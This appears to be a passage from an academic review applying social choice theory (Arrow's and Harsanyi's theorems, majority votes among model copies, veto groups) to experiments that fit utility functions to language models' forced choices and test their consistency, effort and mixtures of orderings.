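Sprumont (2025) notes in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* that testing every triple is enough for up to five outcomes. With six or more, other conditions also apply. The full list has 910 inequalities for six outcomes and 87,472 for seven. For eight there are at least 488,602,996, and nobody has a complete list. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, partly avoid this problem by representing each ranking as a path through a network, which lets researchers test larger sets without writing out the inequalities.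 A list of 500 outcomes is probably still far too long for a complete test, but researchers can check its triples, since one clear failure is enough to rule out a population of consistent rankings.

Offering three or more outcomes at a time would reveal more than offering pairs. Sprumont compares a group split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA with one split evenly between ACB and BCA. In every pair, both groups choose each outcome half the time, as does a lone chooser who flips a coin. But when all three outcomes are offered, the first group never picks B and the second never picks C.

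In 1978, Falmagne found the complete test, for menus of every size, of whether choice probabilities can come from a population of rankings. With three options, the probability of picking A from A and B, minus the probability of picking A from all three, is the share of members who rank C first, A second and B third, since only they choose A over B but switch to C when it is available. Because a share can't be negative, the probabilities pass the test if and only if every share of this kind, calculated from them, is zero or more. Li (2021), in *An Axiomatization of Stochastic Utility*, calls this condition Block–Marschak nonnegativity and notes that it is the only one needed when choices come from a single period. Experiments that use only two-way forced choices can't apply the full test.

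### Votes among copies

Many panels of language models consist of copies of one model, whose answers differ only by chance. Suppose each copy independently picks A over B with probability 0.7. Among three copies, all three pick A with probability 0.343 and exactly two do with probability 0.441, so A wins a majority vote 78 per cent of the time. With nine copies, this rises to 90 per cent. Condorcet found that when voters choose independently and at random in this way, the favourite's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

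The gap between the fitted Bradley–Terry utilities of A and B therefore grows, from 0.85 for a single copy to 1.29 for three and 2.21 for nine. By any measure that gives decisive answers a higher score, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues use for completeness, the panel of nine has more complete preferences than a single copy. But the panel prefers the same things, and the whole difference comes from counting votes.

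Voting also makes choices look more consistent. When the chooser comparing the apartment, the kayak and the ten dollars answered each question once, its answers formed a cycle about 8 per cent of the time. If nine copies vote on each question, the rate drops to about 0.1 per cent. The improvement is smaller when the voters' errors are correlated, which is common in real panels.

A panel of independent copies that decides by voting satisfies weak, moderate or strong transitivity exactly when a single copy does. This is because the panel's choice probability always rises with the single copy's, and equals one half exactly when the single copy's does. This is the main difference between noisy copies and members who truly disagree. In particular, voting among copies can't create a majority cycle if the model's own answers have none.

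However, majority voting makes an existing cycle appear more often. Suppose each copy draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB afresh for every question. One copy's answers to the three pairwise questions form a cycle a third of the time. The majority answers of a panel of nine copies form one 63 per cent of the time, because the panel prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.86 each, compared with 0.67 for a single copy.

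### Arrow's theorem and the ranking a fit imposes

Replacing majority vote with a cleverer rule offers only a limited way out. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two members and three outcomes, no rule for combining the members' rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions. The rule must work for every combination of rankings. If all members strictly prefer A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how the members rank those two, not on where they put C (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Finally, no member may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

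*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) reviews an equivalent version of Arrow's theorem that is more directly relevant to fitting utility functions. Any rule that respects unanimity and independence, and has no dictator, must produce a preference cycle for some combination of rankings. Groups that vote on logically connected statements face a related problem, the discursive dilemma.

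Forced choices bring a group closer to the conditions of Arrow's theorem, because a panel that votes on A against B, without considering C, satisfies independence almost automatically. Randomness softens the result. Sprumont notes that probabilistic versions of unanimity and independence essentially single out the random-member rule, which replaces Arrow's fixed dictator with a member drawn by lot.

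A group can also give up independence. Under the Borda count, members rank all the outcomes in advance. With three outcomes, each member's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The totals always rank the outcomes, possibly with ties. If the group answers every question by comparing these totals, a utility function fits its choices perfectly.

The drawback is that the group's choice between A and B may depend on where members rank C. Suppose 60 per cent of members rank the options ABC and 40 per cent rank them BCA. The average points are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so the group chooses B. If the minority then moves C to the bottom of its ranking, from BCA to BAC, A rises to 1.6 points and the group chooses A, even though no member has changed their ranking of A against B.

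Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a group that answers through a random member amounts to running a Borda count on it. When the researcher asks about every pair equally often, the model orders outcomes by their total share of wins, which is their average Borda score. In the group split 60–40 between ABC and BCA, the fitted model ranks B first and predicts that the group picks A over B 42 per cent of the time, but the group actually does so 60 per cent of the time. This mismatch occurs even though there is no majority cycle. Part of the order in the fitted utilities comes from the researcher's method.

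Giving each outcome its own variance would correct this fit. All members agree that B is better than C and disagree only about whether A belongs at the top or the bottom, so a Thurstonian model with a very large variance for A can match the group's choice probabilities arbitrarily closely. A large variance suggests that a single language model's preference for an outcome varies, but in a collective it may mean that the members have fixed and opposite views of that outcome.

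### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's members submit only rankings. John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 starts from members whose utilities also reflect gambles, and it reaches a more constructive result. The conditions are that each member obeys the expected utility property, that the group does too, that all of them assign the same probabilities to events, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise it, the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members':

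U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o),

give or take a constant. The theorem does not fix the weights. They may even be negative, unless the group also has to follow its members whenever they all strictly prefer one gamble.

A weighted sum of the members' utilities can rank the outcomes differently from every member. If one member assigns utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 to A, B and C, and another assigns 0, 0.8 and 1, then equal weights put B first with a total of 1.6, though neither member ranks it first. This doesn't give the group a new aim, because everything that affects its choice already matters to at least one member.

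This suggests testing whether the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' functions, which is a sharper question than whether a utility function fits the group. Researchers could fit one function to the group and one to each member, using gambles as well as plain outcomes. If the group's function is not a weighted sum and the other conditions hold, the group must sometimes prefer one gamble to another when every member is indifferent between the two. That would be harder to explain by the members' preferences than a good fit is.

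These conditions are strict, however. Majority votes don't measure how much each member cares, so a voting panel generally won't behave like a weighted sum. A group that cares about fairness may not either. Suppose two members both want the only kayak. With equal weights, giving it to either of them has the same value, and so does tossing a coin for it. If the group prefers the coin toss because it is fairer, it violates the expected utility property, under which a gamble is never better than the best of its prizes. This can be seen as a fault in the group or as a reason not to require the property of groups.

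Shared probabilities matter just as much. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts Mongin's finding that the theorem fails when members hold different beliefs, which Mongin attributed to spurious unanimity. For example, a ticket yields a kayak if it rains tomorrow and a bicycle if it doesn't. One member wants only the kayak and thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent. The other wants only the bicycle and thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Each values the prize they want at 1, the other prize at 0 and a shopping voucher at 0.6. Both prefer the ticket, which each expects to be worth 0.8, but only because they disagree about the chance of rain. A group that weights them equally values the ticket at 0.5, whatever chance it assigns to rain, so it chooses the voucher even though both members prefer the ticket.

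Instances of one model may share most of their beliefs at the start, but they are unlikely to keep doing so in an orchestrated team, where they read different files and see different results.

### When every member has a veto

Some groups act only if everyone agrees. Such a rule never forces a member to accept a loss, but it leaves gaps in the group's preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay in which the AI researcher John Wentworth revises an earlier argument, illustrates this with two people who share a pizza and receive offers to swap it for another. They swap only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

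| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David happily switch from mushroom to pepperoni. John vetoes any switch from either of those to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to either of them. So the pair keeps anchovy if it already has it, and otherwise turns it down.

Treating these gaps as indifference fails here as it did for the coffee drinker. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Yet the pair's preferences contain no cycle, and nobody can charge them for a series of swaps that returns them to where they started. Wentworth had earlier concluded that a group can avoid exploitation without a utility function, using financial markets as the main example.

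In a forced-choice experiment, the pair has to pick one of the options. If it treats the option listed first as the one it already has, it will choose anchovy over mushroom in one order and mushroom over anchovy in the other. GPT-4o showed the same pattern when it had to choose between \$3,000 and a car. When the two orders are averaged, the pair splits evenly on both comparisons with anchovy and always picks pepperoni over mushroom. Bradley–Terry predicts about 0.68 for pepperoni over anchovy, 0.68 for anchovy over mushroom and 0.82 for pepperoni over mushroom. Each prediction is off by about 0.18. Telling the group which outcome it currently has, and varying that outcome, would help to distinguish a veto from a letter bias.

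*Why Not Subagents?* argues that such gaps tend not to last. Before any offers arrive, John could promise not to veto moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise not to veto moves from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then rank pepperoni over anchovy over mushroom, with no gap. To keep the deal fair, they could let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both of them like. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that members who can make binding contracts have an incentive to make their group maximise a single utility function.

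If that is right, how well a utility function fits a veto group should depend on whether its members can make and keep promises. The essay presents the argument as a sketch and lists several weak points. The members plan ahead when they sign the contract but think only of the next pizza when they trade, and bargaining over the terms might break down. They must also agree about which offers are likely. If David expects many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and John expects few, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could perhaps add a side bet on the offers.

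## Experiments that fit utilities to single language models

Most of the results above assume that each member of a collective has consistent preferences. The claim that large language models meet this assumption comes mainly from Mazeika and colleagues, who reported in February 2025 that a utility function describes large models' forced choices well, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. Later experiments reproduced the good fit in newer models. They also found inconsistencies that the first tests were unlikely to catch, and little evidence that a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly.

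### The results of February 2025

Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models their questions about 500 outcomes. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. Higher-scoring models answered more decisively, the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, a random triple of outcomes had less than a 1 per cent chance of forming a cycle, compared with 25 per cent if the choices were made by coin flip.

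The fitted utilities did not depend much on how the question was presented. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they correlated strongly across seven languages and across prompts with typing errors or different option labels. They also changed little when the question followed a long software-repair task.

The expected utility property provides a stricter test, because it concerns the distances between utilities as well as their ranks. Mazeika and colleagues used standard lotteries, which state the chances, and implicit lotteries, which leave the model to work them out. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election is an implicit lottery whose utility should equal the average utility of the individual Democrats' victories, weighted by how likely each one is. For both kinds, the gap between the lottery's own fitted utility and the average utility of its prizes was smaller in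 more capable models. In those models, then, distances fitted to choice probabilities agreed better with distances measured by gambles. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, since any value between a gamble's best and worst prize is close to the average when the prizes have similar utilities.

Implicit lotteries also mix a model's preferences with its beliefs, so an odd utility for a Democratic victory could come from either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the two in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then fitting the costs that best explain the decisions given those probabilities.

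Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings, and assigned realistic probabilities that each start would lead to each ending. For example, working hard makes a promotion more likely. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to those implied by the probabilities and the utilities of the endings. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

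Mazeika and colleagues also looked for evidence of utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict each outcome's mean utility and variance from the activations that its description produced. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This shows that the activations contain easily readable information about the ranking, but not that the model uses it when choosing. The probes might also be detecting something related, such as how good an outcome sounds to most people.

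The most striking results concern trade-offs between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utilities of saving N people, then looked for the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life. If the curves have the same slope, this means that the gap between the two countries is as wide as the gap between saving one person and saving ten. Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" lives at this rate. That wording goes beyond the data, which consist of answers to hypothetical questions, and they note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright.

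### Firmer preferences or steadier answers?

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, but the same trends would appear if preferences stayed the same and only the answers became less noisy. For example, the chooser whose single answers about the apartment, the kayak and the ten dollars form a cycle about 8 per cent of the time would produce cycles only 0.5 per cent of the time if the standard deviations of its utilities halved and the means stayed the same. Its answers would also become more decisive and easier to predict.

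Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models are more alike. Noise may explain part of this too, because it lowers the correlation between two sets of estimates.

Reducing noise makes choices orderly only if the chooser has an underlying order. A chooser that settled each pair with a single coin flip and never changed its answer would still form cycles in about a quarter of triples. Both readings therefore imply that the answers of large models mostly follow an order. They differ on whether small models have an underlying order too.

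Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, giving the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of each. For the seven models with public weights, they avoided sampling noise by reading the logits for "A" and "B", the internal scores from which a model computes the probability of each answer.

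Their estimates imply that if one portfolio's expected return were ten percentage points higher than another's, with the risk term in their formula held fixed, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters would pick the better portfolio only about 60 per cent of the time. Gemma 4, with 31 billion, would almost always pick it. Llama would therefore look erratic to anyone who sampled single answers. But after a correction for letter bias, its scores ranked portfolios transitively in 99.4 per cent of the triples that counted, compared with 96.8 per cent for Gemma 4, so it did have an underlying order in this domain. Portfolios with two numbers each are easy to rank, though, and the same model might well have no settled order between a carbon tax and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon.

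The replication by Zhou and Ackerman is consistent with this. They set the temperature to 0, which removed most of the randomness from the answers, and found that model size then made little difference to held-out accuracy. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 93.6 per cent, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 at 93.4. Averaged over all seven models, accuracy ranged from 92.1 per cent for political policies to 98.6 per cent for people of different religions, and no single fit fell below 88.9. In every model, the three highest-ranked groups in the country set were people from African or Asian countries, which resembles the unequal valuations that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

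Buchanan and Foster tested other conditions that a stable utility function should meet. All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Transitivity was 85.7 per cent in Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 95.7 per cent in the other eleven models.

The models did much worse when the menu included a third portfolio. If the third portfolio is inferior to both of the others, it should leave the odds between them unchanged. The average score on this test corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold shift in the odds for Gemma 4 and a shift of about 17 per cent for the small Llama model. The models mostly kept the two original portfolios in the same order, so the third portfolio mainly changed the size of the utility gap between them. A fitted gap between two outcomes may therefore partly reflect which other options were on the menu.

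Buchanan and Foster prove that the rule a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities is a random utility model, with the scores as utilities. The proof covers any network that uses this rule, even an untrained one, so it is not evidence that a particular model has stable preferences. The scores do provide such evidence, because they keep roughly the same order from one question to the next.

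Even that order may have been trained into a model recently and deliberately. Buchanan and Foster chose two levels of risk aversion and fine-tuned the small Llama model towards each, adjusting its weights with further training. Its choices then closely matched both targets. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the preferences arose without anyone intending them.

### Order effects and averaging

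Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of options in both orders and average the results. But a model whose answer depends on which option is labelled "A" has arguably expressed no preference, in which case averaging hides an inconsistency that should count against the model. In an appendix, they argue that models have learned to express indifference through these order effects. The effects are rare in larger models and appear in pairs where the model has no firm favourite. Each model also tends to favour one letter when they occur, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Autenrieth interprets order effects in GPT-5.1 the same way.

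Buchanan and Foster provide the clearest evidence of bias toward one answer letter. They offered each of twelve models 170 choices between two identical portfolios, and nine of the models gave one letter more than 95 per cent of the time on average. Buchanan and Foster also report that the bias matters mainly when the options are identical or nearly so.

But a letter bias can also hide a weak preference, as it may have done when GPT-4o chose between the car and \$3,000. Buchanan and Foster treat such a bias as a fixed bonus added to the score of one option. Suppose the letter A carries a bonus of 3, and the model's score for the car is 1 higher than its score for \$3,000. The model then picks the car 98 per cent of the time when the car is listed first and 12 per cent when it is listed second. The average is 55 per cent, but without the bonus the model would pick the car 73 per cent of the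 time. Averaging the choices removes the bias but makes weak preferences look weaker. Averaging the scores, as Buchanan and Foster do, recovers the 73 per cent, but the providers of many commercial models don't reveal the scores.

Moral choices are a harder test of the indifference reading. *Do large language models rank moral values?* asked five models to choose the morally worse of two short scenes. Each scene violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The six sets of scenes ranged from severe to mild, and each of the 21 pairs in a set appeared in both orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or the pattern of cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set.

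This count overstates the problem, because a single flipped near-tie is enough to change a ranking of seven. Grok's result in one set is harder to dismiss, because reversing the pairs moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad and reversed most of the ranking. Letter bias can produce this pattern. If every pair lists its principles in the same overall sequence, a model that always answers "1" will appear perfectly transitive, and its ranking will reverse when the pairs do. A test for cycles that uses only one order can therefore fail to distinguish letter bias from a preference.

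Of the 60 combinations of model, set and order, 36 had no majority cycles. Coin flips would avoid cycles only about once in 416 attempts, so the models' choices were far from random, although the researchers emphasize the failures. In only 8 of the 60 combinations did the model favor the higher-ranked option in a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made their choices less consistent.

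When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models had a clean ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. This problem most directly concerns studies that pool different scenes under one heading such as "loyalty". Mazeika and colleagues average over two presentations of the same two outcomes, which leaves less room for it.

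### A ladder of outcomes against a fixed alternative

Random triples from a list of 500 outcomes are a poor test for cycles, since most contain at least one easy choice. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked at outcomes that lie close together. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ has more of whatever makes A attractive, the model should also prefer A+ to B. A model that prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+ has cyclic preferences.

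The researchers started with outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making a seven-tier ladder. In the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, the ladder for "A human is happy for ten minutes" runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt. Human reviewers corrected some ladders, then GPT-5.5 checked whether the tiers were in a clear order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. Each tier was then compared with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times, with the order of the two options swapped in half the trials.

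When models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. A higher tier should therefore win at least as often as a lower one against any fixed alternative. Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5 per cent of the pairings of a ladder with an alternative. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, chose human happiness over saving an alligator less often when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and less often again at the top of the ladder.

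The table gives the percentage of pairings without a fall, for the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially those in the GPT-5.4 family. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent, and say it makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

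A fall in the share of wins produces a majority cycle only if the share drops from above one half to below it, so that a better tier loses to an alternative that a worse tier beats. A smaller fall can still produce choices that the Thurstonian model with independent draws cannot fit. For example, if a language model almost always prefers A+ to A, but picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and A+ over B only 80 per cent of the time, its choices violate moderate stochastic transitivity, which the Thurstonian model requires.

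It is less clear how serious the failures are. Ajayi and colleagues used temperature 0, so a model that leans 51 per cent towards one answer gives that answer every time. A slight shift in the underlying probabilities can therefore turn a run of wins into a run of losses. They observe that the models commit decisively to their answers, but at this temperature even a very hesitant model would appear decisive. Their other measures suggest that most curves have roughly the right shape. The best-fitting curve without reversals explained 93 per cent of the variation on average, and an outcome's tier helped to predict held-out answers for 95 per cent of ladders.

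Flat curves also score well. If a model always answers "A", each option wins half its trials at every tier, and the model gets a perfect score. This may inflate the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose curves were notably flat and showed a clear rise or fall less often than those of any other model. A flat curve can be sensible, for instance if no amount of brief happiness outweighs a life, but it gives the model little chance to fail.

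GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chat training, had the opposite problem. The researchers read its probabilities directly, so exact ties were rare and even the smallest dip counted as a failure. It scored 10.1 per cent, though the best-fitting curve without reversals explained 96 per cent of the variation in its probabilities. The slides present this low score as strong support for the idea that base models are mixtures of many personas, but it may result more from the scoring method.

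Ajayi and colleagues also found more failures on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. The comparison is based on one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species.

The ladders are consistent with the rate of under 1 per cent that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because a model can rank distant outcomes reliably but near neighbours inconsistently, and a random sample of triples contains few near neighbours. But the ladders do undermine the inference from a low average rate to a coherent set of values that would carry over to new cases. The type of ladder probably matters as well. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that vary only in number, on which models do best. In Zhou and Ackerman's fits, utility rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals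 saved.

### Do fitted utilities predict what a model does?

When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is well above chance if there were more than a few candidate outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They had a simulated panel of six citizens vote on each of thousands of forced choices, then trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to match the votes. The model's agreement with the panel's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of its open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. They say that training mostly preserved the link between the model's utilities and its open-ended answers, but that link was already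 weak in this small model.

Zhou and Ackerman ran a more demanding test in June 2026. They asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as a person who would rather save elephants than cockroaches probably would. Each of seven models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's fitted ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

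The researchers compared 8,400 pairs of texts this way, and 3,865 of them had a winner. They also ran three controls to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice the difference.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
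| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

The high-ranked outcome did not clearly help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort clearly helped in 25 of them. The plea also changed the texts measurably, for instance by making the essays longer and their vocabulary rarer. The promised outcomes produced no such differences once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

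Several explanations for the missing effect fail. The models were not already doing their best, because a plea for effort produced texts that were easily better than their ordinary ones, while texts written for high-ranked outcomes were no better than ordinary. Larger gaps in utility did not improve the writing, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not change the result.

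The models might not have believed that the sponsor would pay. Harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the work in the same kind of competition, which suggests that the models did believe it. This evidence is only partly convincing, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects. A model might therefore react to the description of such a project whether or not it believes that anyone will pay for it.

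Developers also train models to write well regardless of the stakes, and this training may have removed a link between preference and effort that would otherwise exist. Zhou and Ackerman tested only models with such training, and they left out the most advanced models because of cost.

Their result is compatible with the one about open questions. Naming a painting requires a model to choose between outcomes, but writing an essay for a sponsor does not. The fitted utilities may influence a model's choices without affecting its effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 experiment by Slama and colleagues that fits this distinction, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

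The evidence on refusals is mixed. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Tim fitted Bradley–Terry scores to models' values and compared them with the models' behaviour in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. On a small set of comparisons, the scores matched most models' behaviour well. But when Tim reworded requests on the borderline of refusal to appeal to a model's preferred values, the model generally refused or complied as before.

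## Whether one model's choices come from one ordering or several

An academic adviser meets a student every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and each time the student offers her a choice of two places on campus. She picks whichever is closer to the room where she teaches, and she teaches in a different building on each of those days. Over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. The totals form a cycle, which makes the student doubt her rationality, but her ranking is consistent on any given day.

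In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober question decades of reports that people and animals have intransitive preferences. They reexamined more than 20 such studies and found that most of the data were compatible with choosers who move between several consistent rankings.

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", a set of latent perspectives that are each consistent but disagree with one another. Their reason is that a model learns from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and developers then train it further on the judgements of many annotators, who may disagree too. They mean only that the model behaves as if it had such perspectives, and they don't propose a mechanism. If they are right, a single model resembles a group in which a randomly picked member answers each question.

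### The experiment

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks. In the two tasks with correct answers, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two tasks call for judgement, and the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas.

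Each task gave the models all 1,225 pairs, in both orders and in four wordings. Some wordings assigned the model a role, such as a professional comedian. The options had random letters as labels instead of the usual A and B.

The first analysis checks whether a single noisy ordering could have produced the answers. It relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the choice between the top and bottom items of a triple to be at least as one-sided as the other two. The test has four steps:

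1. Rank the items by their average share of wins.
2. Use this ranking to compute the average shortfall from strong transitivity over all triples.
3. Fit a null model, in which the probability of a win depends only on the gap between two items' average shares. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.
4. Generate 1,000 artificial data sets from that curve and see how large the shortfall gets by chance.

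Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and the excess over chance remained. It ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on moral dilemmas.

These controls are incomplete. When the order is fixed, a bias towards the first option still favours one item in each pair, depending on the items' places in the researchers' list, and this alone can break strong transitivity. Pooling the two orders solves that problem, but the pooled analysis also mixes the four wordings. Averaging the two orders within each wording would avoid both problems.

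The letters used to label the options could also make a model's preferences look inconsistent. The published pseudocode draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for all of that pair's trials. If the experiment ran this way, a model that favours the letter K would favour the same item every time the pair came up, and the items that benefit would vary at random from pair to pair. Chawla and colleagues mention a separate check for label effects but concentrate on wording and order.

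The null model is also approximate because its derivation assumes that the items' underlying scores are close together. This assumption may not hold for models that answer many questions almost unanimously.

### Drawing an ordering, then an answer

The second analysis fits a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture produces an answer in three steps:

1. Draw one component, k, with probability πₖ. Each component has its own scores for all 50 items, and so its own ordering.
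2. With probability αₖ, ignore the scores and flip a fair coin. This allows for models that say they are picking at random.
3. Otherwise, choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, using that component's scores.

The probability of choosing A over B is therefore

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θₖA − θₖB))].

Suppose one component has weight 0.6 and scores A two points above B, while another has weight 0.4 and scores B one point above A. If each component's choice is a coin flip a tenth of the time, the first chooses A with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.29. The mixture chooses A with probability 0.62, which looks like a mild preference for A, although neither component has one.

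Chawla and colleagues summarise each fit by an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, they found three components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which count as about 2.6 orderings.

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
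| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Human raters | 2.6 | – | – | – |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

The highest figures are the least certain. The mixture allows at most five components, so a result of 4.9 is close to the maximum. When Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with known components, it recovered them well when there were one to three but less well when there were five, especially those with little weight. It also seems unlikely that DeepSeek-R1 has more moral outlooks than the whole crowd of human raters. The human data may be too sparse to reveal the rarer ones.

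The human components make sense as moral positions. The largest ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The next largest roughly reverses this, ranking doctors and executives high. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The components of the older Gemma 3 are harder to interpret. One of them ranks pregnant women high but infants in strollers low.

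### Denver

Models can also have several orderings in tasks that don't involve values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, rank it third, almost level with New York. The component with the most weight ranks it 41st of the 50 cities. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8 per cent violate strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. Qwen 2.5's rankings of Louisville are similarly inconsistent.

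When DeepSeek-R1 judges city populations, its component scores mostly follow the true figures but disagree about a few cities on which the model's knowledge is unreliable. The model presumably has no conflicting values about a city's size. Chawla and colleagues call this disagreement structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas. But only the factual tasks have known correct answers. Some of the disagreement between moral components could also be confusion, for instance about what a short description of a pedestrian implies, and counting the orderings wouldn't show whether it is.

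### Does the mixture predict better?

Adding components nearly always makes a mixture match the data it was fitted to more closely, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

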